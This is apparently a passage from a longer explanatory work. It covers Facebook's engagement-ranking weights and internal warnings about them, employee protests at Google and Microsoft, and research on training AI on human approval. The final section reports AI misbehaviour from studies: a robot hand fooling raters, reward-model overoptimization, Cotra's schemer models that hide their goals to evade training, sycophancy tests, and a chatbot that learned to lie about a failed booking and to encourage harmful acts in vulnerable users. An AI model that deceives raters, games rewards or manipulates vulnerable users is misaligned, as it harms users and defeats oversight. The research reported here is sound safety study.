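| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five different words or similar units of text. (Hagey and Horwitz report 30 points for the event reply, but the two accounts agree on the other weights.) Facebook could then adjust the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

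Facebook's staff had little more than a month to set these weights. They surveyed over 69,000 users in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also ran experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write in return. A high weight therefore meant, in part, that a response encouraged people to keep posting, whether or not it was friendly.

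Suppose two posts reach the same number of people, and every response comes from an equally close friend. A like is worth 1 point, an angry face 5, and a comment of a full sentence 30. A photo of a garden gets 100 likes and scores 100 points. A post about a local scandal gets 10 likes and 30 angry faces and scores 160, so it ranks higher even though the photo drew two and a half times as many responses. If five of the angry readers also write a full sentence each, the scandal post's score rises to 310.

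The multiplier for closeness could offset this. If all the responses to the scandal came from strangers, its 310 points would shrink to 93, just below the photo, but an argument among friends would keep its full score. The actual feed used many other factors, including predictions of how people would respond, so the example shows only the direction of the weights' effect. Facebook also counted an angry face as five likes, even though it may mean that the reader dislikes the post.

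A company spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She said it was based on considerable research and that the company had tested three versions on some users before launch.

### What Facebook's researchers found

By the company's own measures, the change worked. It slowed the fall in comments and, in most tests, raised the number of people who used Facebook each day. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and users found them more meaningful. The effect on time spent is less clear. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a 2019 research note described by Metz lists time spent on the News Feed among the measures that rose.

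The warnings began within months. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 presentation in which an employee asked whether ranking was good at all. The employee acknowledged that people used Facebook less whenever the company switched ranking off, but argued that because a ranked feed hides posts from "friends" a user doesn't care about, adding more of them has no downside for the user, and those loose connections help bad content spread further. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments. That summer, data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse.

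In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded his most divisive articles, citing a post about white people that had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change and had an interest in reversing it, but a Facebook researcher checked Facebook's own data and reported in a memo that November that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The pattern extended to a sample of 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher compared such content to fast food and warned that some publishers would profit from it at their readers' expense.

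Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. According to an internal report from April 2019, the social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain said they felt trapped in negative campaigning. This is weaker evidence than the click data, since politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own choices, and Spain was in a bitter dispute over Catalan independence. A Facebook spokesman, Andy Stone, said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social networks existed. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for political division as a whole, but it does not address the researchers' narrower finding that the company was rewarding people for adding to it.

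Facebook changed the formula much faster when usage suffered than when researchers reported on outrage. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September it was using a different balance in 11 countries, with more recommended video.

### The fixes and the test they had to pass

Facebook's integrity team worked to improve the quality and trustworthiness of what people saw. In April 2019 one data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Researchers had found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common in reshared material.

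The team later focused on a part of the formula called downstream MSI. It raised a post in a user's feed if Facebook's software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore rise because people the user had never met were expected to argue about it. Early tests showed that weakening this boost for political and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

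Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects and more countries. Facebook was already making changes in a few places, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. Stepanov wrote to colleagues in April 2020 that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

This condition made the proposal very hard to approve. The team had complained that MSI counted angry arguments as a success, so a fix that reduced those arguments would almost certainly reduce MSI. In the earlier example, moving readers from the scandal to the garden photo could lower Facebook's total by up to 210 points, and the test would count this as a loss even if every reader were happier. Zuckerberg could reasonably want to know how much a fix would reduce MSI, but he could not judge from MSI whether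 the fix was worth the drop.

Employees made more progress with the emoji weights. Facebook had already cut the angry face from 5 points to 1.5, and in September 2020 it announced that the angry face would soon count for nothing. It also planned to ignore deleted comments and comments of a single character. Here is what the lower weights do to the two posts in the example, if a significant comment is still worth 30 points:

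| Weight of an angry face | Garden photo | Scandal, reactions only | Scandal with five comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 160 | 310 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 55 | 205 |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 160 |

At the lower weights, the photo ranks first if people only click on emojis. Once they start arguing in the comments, the scandal ranks first at every weight. When staff chose zero, they considered public reaction as well as the effect on users. They wrote in the July 2020 proposal that they had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

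Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had an integrity team because people will find ways to exploit any optimisation. In August 2021 Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. The integrity team had made much the same case to Zuckerberg more than a year earlier.

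### Why some integrity staff stayed

Much of this is public because Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager who had worked on its Civic Integrity team, disclosed documents to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, puts the collection at more than 1,300 documents. The documents include research reports, product proposals and staff discussions, so some record a tested result and others only one employee's opinion.

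In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen told senators that she had joined Facebook because she thought it could bring out the best in people, but had come to believe that its products harmed children and weakened democracy. At the hearing on 5 October 2021, she argued that ranking by engagement is dangerous without safety systems, and that Facebook had not introduced those systems in most of the world's languages (MIT Technology Review, 2021). On this view, integrity staff were doing essential work, but the company had given them too little reach.

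Other employees shared Haugen's frustration. After supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, one wrote on an internal message board that "we've been fueling this fire for a long time", according to Michigan Public (2021).

Arturo Béjar gave a fuller account of why he stayed at Facebook, left and came back. He led the company's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015, and he stayed because he thought it was succeeding. In his *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he explained that his group found that well over 90% of the problems people reported broke no company rule, so deleting posts could not solve them. The group built a tool that asked teenagers what was happening, how they felt and how strongly, and then offered help based on their answers. At first, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed the questions. After much redesign, 82% did, even though there were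 more steps.

Béjar left partly to spend time with his family, and felt good about what he had built. Then his daughter and her friends, from the age of 14, repeatedly faced harassment and unwanted sexual advances on social media. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram, which Facebook owned, to find out why. He found that the tools for bullied teenagers were gone and that nobody on the safety team knew of the earlier work. His first six years show that a committed insider can make a product safer, but that little of the work may survive after that person leaves unless the company makes safety a lasting goal.

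He stayed for two more years and collected evidence for the company's leaders. On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified, he sent it to Zuckerberg, Sheryl Sandberg, Chris Cox and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. In surveys, 51% of Instagram users said they had had a bad experience in the past week. Only 1% of those people reported the content, and only 2% of the reports led to its removal, so about 10 in every 100,000 users got the content taken down. Among users aged 13 to 15, the first figures suggested that 24.4% had received unwanted advances within a week. The research team later revised this to 13%.

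By Béjar's account, Sandberg was sympathetic but proposed nothing, Mosseri asked for a meeting, and Zuckerberg did not reply. Tech Newsday's *Former Meta employee alleges company ignored teen harms* (2023) reported that Béjar had once considered the executives supportive but concluded that they had repeatedly chosen not to deal with the problem. His warning was mainly about harassment and unwanted contact, and only partly about ranking, but it shares a cause with the dispute over MSI. Béjar argued that managers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, worked towards whatever the company measured, and that it set no targets for reducing the harm teenagers described. In his testimony, he asked regulators to make companies publish figures on such harm.

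Pay and a sense of purpose also kept people in place. In a 2017 talk, *Questioning What You Do*, Harris quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that people will not question what their salary depends on, and added that work they regard as their purpose is even harder to question. This may be especially true of safety staff, whose purpose is to reduce the harm. An integrity team can also end up like Hirschman's official doubters, whose objections everyone expects and can therefore discount. Backstrom came close to treating the team this way when he offered its existence as a reason to accept the risks of optimising. Still, people who stayed argued for and won two real changes, the limits on downstream MSI and the removal of points for angry faces.

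### The 2026 trials and settlement

Staff warnings and internal research became evidence in court. In 2023 a coalition of 29 states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children and had hidden what it knew about the risks. The states also accused Meta of illegally collecting data about children under 13. Meta denied the allegations.

School districts brought a separate group of cases to make social media companies pay for the costs of a mental health crisis among their pupils. The first was due for trial in Oakland, California, in June 2026. Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reported that Meta settled it in May, after YouTube, Snap and TikTok had settled.

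The states' case went to trial in Oakland that August. Béjar testified that internal research showed young users encountered harm far more often than Meta had disclosed. The states also questioned Mosseri about "Take a Break", a feature he had promoted publicly. An internal document reported that 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*.

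On 26 August, in the trial's second week, Meta agreed to settle for up to about $17 billion over ten years. It will pay at least $12.1 billion, and another $5 billion if other major platforms adopt similar protections (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*, 2026). Some reports gave a total of $18 billion because they included settlements of other lawsuits (Insurance Journal, *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims*, 2026).

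NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to stop displaying the number of likes and other reactions on minors' posts, and to offer young users a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta will also turn off their notifications by default at night and during school hours, much as Harris had proposed reducing interruptions in 2013. An independent auditor will have broad access to the company's information and may speak directly to the states' attorneys general.

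The settlement also addresses the competition that Harris described. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, the default limit for minors falls from two hours to one. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the plan's success depended on the other platforms following.

The deal still needed Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's approval when the parties announced it. Because Meta settled, the trial ended without a verdict on whether the company had deliberately addicted children or misled the public. According to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), thousands of similar lawsuits by individuals and school districts were still under way, and the agreement with the states does not directly affect them.

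## Employee protests at Google and Microsoft, 2018–2025

Facebook's integrity staff wanted the company to weaken a measure central to its main product. In 2018 thousands of Google employees made a simpler request, to end one contract, and largely succeeded. The best-known protests at Google and Microsoft over the next few years were about issues such as military work, censorship and surveillance rather than approval signals. But they show when objecting from within, which Hirschman called voice, changed a company's decision.

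### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, put the contract's value at $9 million and report that many people saw it as a trial run for a $10 billion Pentagon contract.

In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Google defended the deal. A spokesman said most people had signed before the company could explain the work, which it later described as "non-offensive", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Executives then debated the contract in front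 of staff with some of the letter's writers, but this did little to calm them.

About a dozen Google employees resigned in protest against a Pentagon contract. One told Gizmodo that they had grown less and less impressed with how the company treated people's concerns (*Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, 2018). More than 1,000 AI researchers signed a letter supporting the protest.

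Nine influential software engineers at Google refused a request from managers to build an "air gap", a physical separation between machines holding government data and all others. Google needed the feature to compete for secure government contracts. Boag and colleagues cite reporting that it was not very difficult to build and that Google could easily have found other engineers to do it. The nine therefore had power mainly because Google did not want to alienate them.

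On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, as Fortune reported in *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). A week later Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, or surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms. It said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

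Google did less than the employees had asked for. It let the contract expire instead of cancelling it, and its new principles did not rule out all warfare technology. Software that sorts drone footage can help someone choose a target even if injury is not its principal purpose, so Google could have argued that the principles allowed Maven.

Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that Google removed the weapons pledge from its public website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later reached about 1,000. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

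Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told the reporter that layoffs had weakened employees' position. She also said that Google had learned from Maven and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused them, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk".

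### A censored search engine and a disputed paper

Google employees also campaigned against Project Dragonfly, an effort to launch a censored search engine in China. Jack Poulson, a senior scientist, resigned over what he called a "forfeiture of our values", and Google cancelled the project. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, counts the campaigns against Dragonfly and Maven as early protests that quickly achieved their goals. Dragonfly was probably easier to give up than an established product, because Google had not launched it and no users depended on it.

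The dispute over Timnit Gebru's research was about language models themselves. Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" with colleagues. It examined the models' environmental impact, financial costs and biases, and recommended that developers choose and document training data more carefully. This was an early warning from inside a company that built such models, but it concerned their size and training text, not human approval.

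Gebru left Google in December 2020 while she was trying to publish the paper. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) calls her departure a firing, but Google maintained that she had resigned. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. The next month, FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, suspended Google's sponsorship. The organisers made no demands, and Boag and colleagues interpret the suspension as an attempt to deter other companies from acting as Google had.

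Google could drop Maven and carry on with its main business, but it was harder for the company to act on a paper that questioned the kind of model it was trying to build. The team's job was to find such problems, but a company can employ people to look for dangers without agreeing to act on what they find. Microsoft later laid off one of its AI ethics teams, saying it had moved people into the groups that build its products.

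### Microsoft and the Israeli military

At Microsoft, protesters wanted the company to stop supplying Azure, its cloud computing service, to the Israeli military. In 2025 Joe Lopez, an engineer, interrupted the chief executive's keynote speech. That August, demonstrators gathered at Microsoft's offices in Redmond, Washington, as shown in The National's *Microsoft disables services to unit in Israel's Ministry of Defence* (2025). Microsoft dismissed several employees who protested, including Lopez.

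On 6 August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored millions of phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*, the unit also used AI to analyse the recordings. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. Its privacy rules did not allow it to open a customer's files, so it examined its own financial statements, internal documents and emails.

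On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. It had therefore switched off certain cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so it could do this without accepting the protesters' wider case against working for the Israeli military.

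Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity to Israel, and Amnesty International noted that it still supplied the defence ministry with other products, some for military purposes. The surveillance may also have continued on another company's servers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* summarises reports that Unit 8200 apparently moved the recordings within days of The Guardian's article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

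It is unclear how much the protesters contributed. Smith acknowledged that many employees cared about the subject, but he thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Protests had begun before the article appeared, and Microsoft switched off the services seven weeks after it. The new evidence may have been decisive, though a company with fewer employees protesting might have reviewed it more slowly.

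### When protest worked

Google and Microsoft gave way on things they could separate from the rest of their business: a contract, an unlaunched product and one customer's subscriptions. News coverage added to the pressure, especially at Microsoft. The number of people who signed and the standing of the nine engineers also added to the pressure at Google.

Employee protests sometimes failed even with outside support. In 2019 hundreds of employees at GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, asked it to cancel a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. More than 700 outside developers supported them in an open letter. Boag and colleagues point out that this was too little pressure to make GitHub drop the contract, because it had tens of millions of users.

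Much larger protests could change a company's own rules. In November 2018, more than 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. By the following February, Google had stopped forcing employees to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court.

Boag and colleagues think a small, vocal minority could win in 2017 and 2018 partly because companies feared losing skilled staff to competitors. Companies then learned that if employees did no more than write an open letter, they could put up with some bad publicity and wait. Some employees turned to slower methods. MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022) reports that tech workers formed 12 unions in 2021, more than in any earlier year, mostly at smaller organisations.

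How people leave may also matter. Abdalla asked current and recent Google and Microsoft employees, who had all taken part in protests, to compare 37 kinds of action. They judged resigning in open protest to be much more effective than resigning quietly, and only slightly riskier. This is weak evidence, because only five people completed the full exercise and they were giving opinions about what works. But it fits Hirschman's point that managers learn little about what went wrong when people leave silently.

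A company would find it much harder to give up an approval signal than a contract, because the signal shapes the product that most customers use. Facebook's employees could get the company to change how many points an angry-face reaction earned, but the company kept engagement as its broader goal.

### What the famous cases leave out

Journalists cover large companies and dramatic conflicts, so the well-known protests are a biased sample of what happens when employees object. Even systematic collections have this problem. Tan and Nedzhvetskaya's *Collective Action In Tech* (2020), an archive built mainly from news reports, lists 506 actions by tech workers, the latest from 2022. Boag and colleagues took the entries about ethics up to 2021 and sorted them into 150 separate actions:

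| Type of action | Number |
|---|---|
| Letters and petitions | 73 |
| Assemblies of protest or support | 13 |
| Protest strikes | 11 |
| New institutions, such as unions | 9 |
| Other | 44 |

The archive contained no strike by a majority of a company's workers.

Abdalla searched US newspapers for actions at Google and Microsoft alone, up to March 2025, and found 153. They included 33 anonymous leaks, 33 petitions or similar internal protests, and 25 lawsuits. The most common cause was the employees' own pay and conditions, with 43 actions, compared with 22 for the Palestinian and anti-war causes combined. Only about 40% of the actions were also in the archive, which suggests that each collection misses many. Neither can include an engineer who raised a concern in a meeting and got it fixed, or who gave up and said nothing more.

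In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they worked on, what they did about them, and what made acting easier or harder. The survey ran for 87 days in 2022 and received 115 replies, mostly from North America and Europe. Respondents had been coding for 17 years on average. The researchers then interviewed 21 of them, only one of whom worked at a very large technology company at the time. People chose whether to take part, so the study cannot show how common such concerns are.

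Seventeen respondents were worried about military uses, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. Only two mentioned contributing to addictive products, the worry closest to the one about engagement.

The bigger the thing an engineer objected to, the harder it was to change. When one interviewee reported an error in safety simulations for construction cranes, the company investigated eagerly because several cranes elsewhere had recently had serious accidents. He also objected to a feature that rounded off the coordinates of houses and could wrongly deny people insurance, and suggested marking borderline houses for a further check. The client refused, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising his concern because he would be "asking to shut down the business".

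Some engineers persuaded managers by giving them a business reason. One, who was worried about software that identifies people from their faces, told managers that the team was too small to build it and persuaded them to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. Others asked for a different project or quietly did poor work. An engineer on hospital software refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update and told a manager to discipline or fire him. The managers then reconsidered the update.

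Refusing or leaving work had mixed results, which complicates Wiener's point about replaceability. How replaceable someone is seems to depend on the project and the person. One respondent turned down a contract on ethical grounds, and the company hired someone else. He came to think it would have been better to take the job and do it badly. Another engineer heard that a client had cancelled the project after he left. A third doubted that his old team could finish without him, because nobody else on it was a strong enough programmer.

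Money was a common obstacle, especially for people with families to support. Engineers on work visas also risked having to leave the country if they lost their jobs. Hostile managers discouraged objections, and so did friendly ones, because people did not want to upset them. The strain was severe for one engineer, who left several jobs over ethical concerns and recalled vomiting in the car park before work. Hardly anyone mentioned unions, and the one interviewee who had tried to organise one did so alone.

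*A New Digital Divide* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) surveyed 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Asked how they would respond to pressure to build something that restricted people's freedoms, such as a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens, 74% said they would still build it. The other 26% said they would refuse or escalate the matter. Developers at social media and advertising companies were the most willing to go ahead, and more than half said they would do so without significant objection. The sample was not representative, and people may overstate their own courage, so the share who would comply in practice could be higher.

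## What researchers predicted about training on approval, and what tests found

Warnings about approval signals appeared in research papers and blog posts, whereas the protests at Google and Microsoft were mostly about who would use a technology and for what. Several of the warnings came from people developing the method, who predicted that models would learn to look good to raters without being good, and that too much training would make the models worse. A writer outside the labs added that a very capable model might only pretend to share its trainers' aims. Researchers have since tested much of this.

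### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) announced the method that Christiano and colleagues had developed with DeepMind, another AI lab. It reported the successful backflip and also a failure, in which the simulated robot hand described earlier moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The raters' choices rewarded a real grasp and an apparent one equally, and training produced the apparent one. This could happen without the robot intending to deceive anyone. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, who wrote OpenAI's announcement, concluded more generally that the method works only as well as the rater's intuition about what looks correct, and that it can produce behaviour that tricks the rater. They published this more than five years before ChatGPT, so it is an early warning in the strict sense.

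The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped raters judge depth. This worked because they already knew what had gone wrong. Someone rating a confident answer about medicine has no similar aid unless a developer has worked out in advance which mistakes to make visible.

### How too much training makes a model worse

OpenAI next used the method to train models that summarise Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, about 80 contractors compared pairs of summaries. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) trained on their choices outperformed one about nine times larger that had only imitated human examples. The contractors tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models ended up writing the longest ones allowed. Length explained a minority of the improvement. After adjusting for length,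 people preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 65% of the time, down from 70%.

The researchers then deliberately overtrained some models by weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and asked contractors to judge the results. Their paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), reports that quality rose at first and then fell, and that the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences. Summarizing a post by a 28-year-old man who wondered if he was too old to take up gymnastics, the overtrained model wrote that a "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and ended with a profane demand for a change of policy. The reward model had learned from a narrow range of summaries, so its scores were unreliable for text this different.

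Gao, Schulman and Hilton, all at OpenAI, measured the rise and fall precisely in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they used a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, in place of humans. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a language model to score well on a smaller reward model and checked the results against the gold model.

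The simplest way to push is called best-of-*n*. The language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest, so a larger *n* means more pressure. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler distance from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the small reward model. The gain grows in proportion to d and the loss in proportion to its square, so the loss eventually exceeds the gain. The score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. With reinforcement learning the curve has the same general shape, but the expression in brackets becomes a − b × log d.

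For best-of-*n*, d² equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Taking a = 1 and b = 0.25, which are invented values, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to pick from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The small reward model's score keeps rising down the table. A developer who looked only at that score would choose the bottom row, which gives a worse result than picking from ten answers. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it successfully predicted the results of later tests with up to 60,000.

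If the reward model's mistakes were only well-behaved random noise, more optimization pressure would bring smaller gains but never a loss. Gao and colleagues think quality falls instead of levelling off mainly because of answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were better in every comparison it learned from, it may reward length itself, even after extra length has stopped helping.

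Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. In these experiments, penalizing a model for drifting from its starting point worked like stopping the training early. A model trained with the penalty did no better than one that had drifted the same distance without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work that found the same rise and fall in methods that skip the reward model.

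The experiment leaves out flattery, though. The gold model's choices were correct by definition, so Gao and colleagues could measure only a reward model's errors in predicting its raters' choices, not the raters' own errors in judging quality. More data helps with the first kind of error, but if raters like flattery, it also makes the reward model match that preference more closely.

### Saints, sycophants and schemers

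Ajeya Cotra, who did not work at an AI lab, considered what raters' mistakes would mean for much more capable models. In a 2021 guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*, Cotra asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are saints, who care about the child's long-term interests; some are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term; and some are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

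An eight-year-old can't devise a test that only a saint would pass. If the child asks applicants to explain their plans, a sycophant will offer the plan that sounds best to a child, and if each applicant runs things for a trial period, a schemer will behave perfectly until it ends.

People training a very capable model are in the child's position. Training adjusts the connections in a network to raise its score, regardless of how the network gets that score. Cotra illustrates this with imaginary objects called "thneebs". If all the thneebs in the training pictures are red and have the same shape, a network that identifies them by colour scores as well as one that identifies them by shape. In practice, networks tend to learn the colour, even if the programmers had the shape in mind. In the same way, a model that tries to help people and a model that only seeks their approval behave alike wherever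 people judge correctly. Where people are mistaken, the two models behave differently, and the one that seeks approval scores higher.

Cotra's sycophants could do much worse than flatter people. A financial advice model rewarded when clients seem to be making money might put their money into Ponzi schemes, and a journalism model rewarded for attracting readers might invent outrageous stories. Developers would later discover some of this behaviour and penalise it, but Cotra thought it very unclear whether the penalties would make the models honest or only better at hiding what they did.

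Unlike the sycophant, which is a warning about approval, the schemer is a warning about AI that escapes human control. To become a schemer, a model has to pick up a goal that happens to coincide with winning approval early in training, work out that it is being trained, and hide the goal so that further training won't remove it. Cotra reported deep disagreement about this. Optimists doubted that models would have long-term goals, and thought that rewarding honesty where people can check it would probably produce honesty elsewhere. Pessimists thought long-term goals would emerge because they help with hard tasks, and that people would have little time to practise dealing with schemers before the schemers became powerful.

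### Testing for flattery

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested the mildest case, sycophancy, using questions that language models had written. In each one, an imaginary user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question about politics, philosophy or language research. A model is sycophantic on this test if it picks the position that suits the user's biography. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reuses these prompts.

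*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises an early test from inside a lab, which found that large models agreed with the user's stated opinion even before RLHF, and that RLHF neither strengthened nor removed this tendency. The test therefore found the behaviour that people had predicted but cast doubt on the cause they had given for it. Later reruns produced conflicting results. One found that large Google models were sycophantic before further training and more so after it, while another found that OpenAI's models were hardly sycophantic before further training.

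Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used mostly questions with right answers. Nearly all of them worked at Anthropic, from which Mrinank Sharma later resigned. They tested five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in four ways:

- They asked for comments on an argument, a poem or a solution to a maths problem. The comments were more favourable if the user claimed to like the text or to have written it.
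- After a correct answer, they replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They added a hesitant guess to a factual question. A wrong guess lowered accuracy by up to 27%, in Meta's Llama 2.
- They attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked directly.

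Sharma and colleagues then tested whether people reward this behaviour when they choose between answers. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's own preference data, had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and calculated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

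The researchers also compared flattering answers with truthful ones, using 266 common misconceptions. For each misconception, they generated 4,096 answers that agreed with it and kept the most convincing. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the flattering answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. The difference suggests that flattering answers often beat bare corrections because they were fuller and better argued.

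Human raters did much the same. Five crowd workers judged each pair without access to the internet. They tended to choose the helpful correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder. They had not held the mistaken beliefs, which should have made the task easier for them than for a real user who did.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the effect of selecting answers by the reward model's score. They told a model to flatter and used the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of 4,096 answers. This reduced flattery, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge chose. When Anthropic trained Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy grew during reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

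### Training on users' thumbs-ups

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what would happen if companies trained on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from users rather than ratings from crowd workers, who are paid to compare answers carefully. The researchers worked at universities and independent research programmes, not at the companies building leading chatbots. They took a small Meta model that already had safety training, then repeatedly let it talk to simulated users and trained it on the ratings. Another language model played the users and gave the ratings.

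In one setting, the chatbot tries to book a flight but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a thumbs-down if told about it. The chatbot learned to claim that it had booked the flight, or to talk the user out of the trip by, for example, mentioning the weather. This is the same problem as with the robot hand, except that the chatbot hides the failure by lying. In another setting, users talked about wanting to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and gave better ratings if the chatbot encouraged them, which it learned to do within a few rounds.

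Most people would not reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users vulnerable. Even when 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This happens because a model's answers depend on the information it has about the user, so it can get more reward from one group without losing any from the rest.

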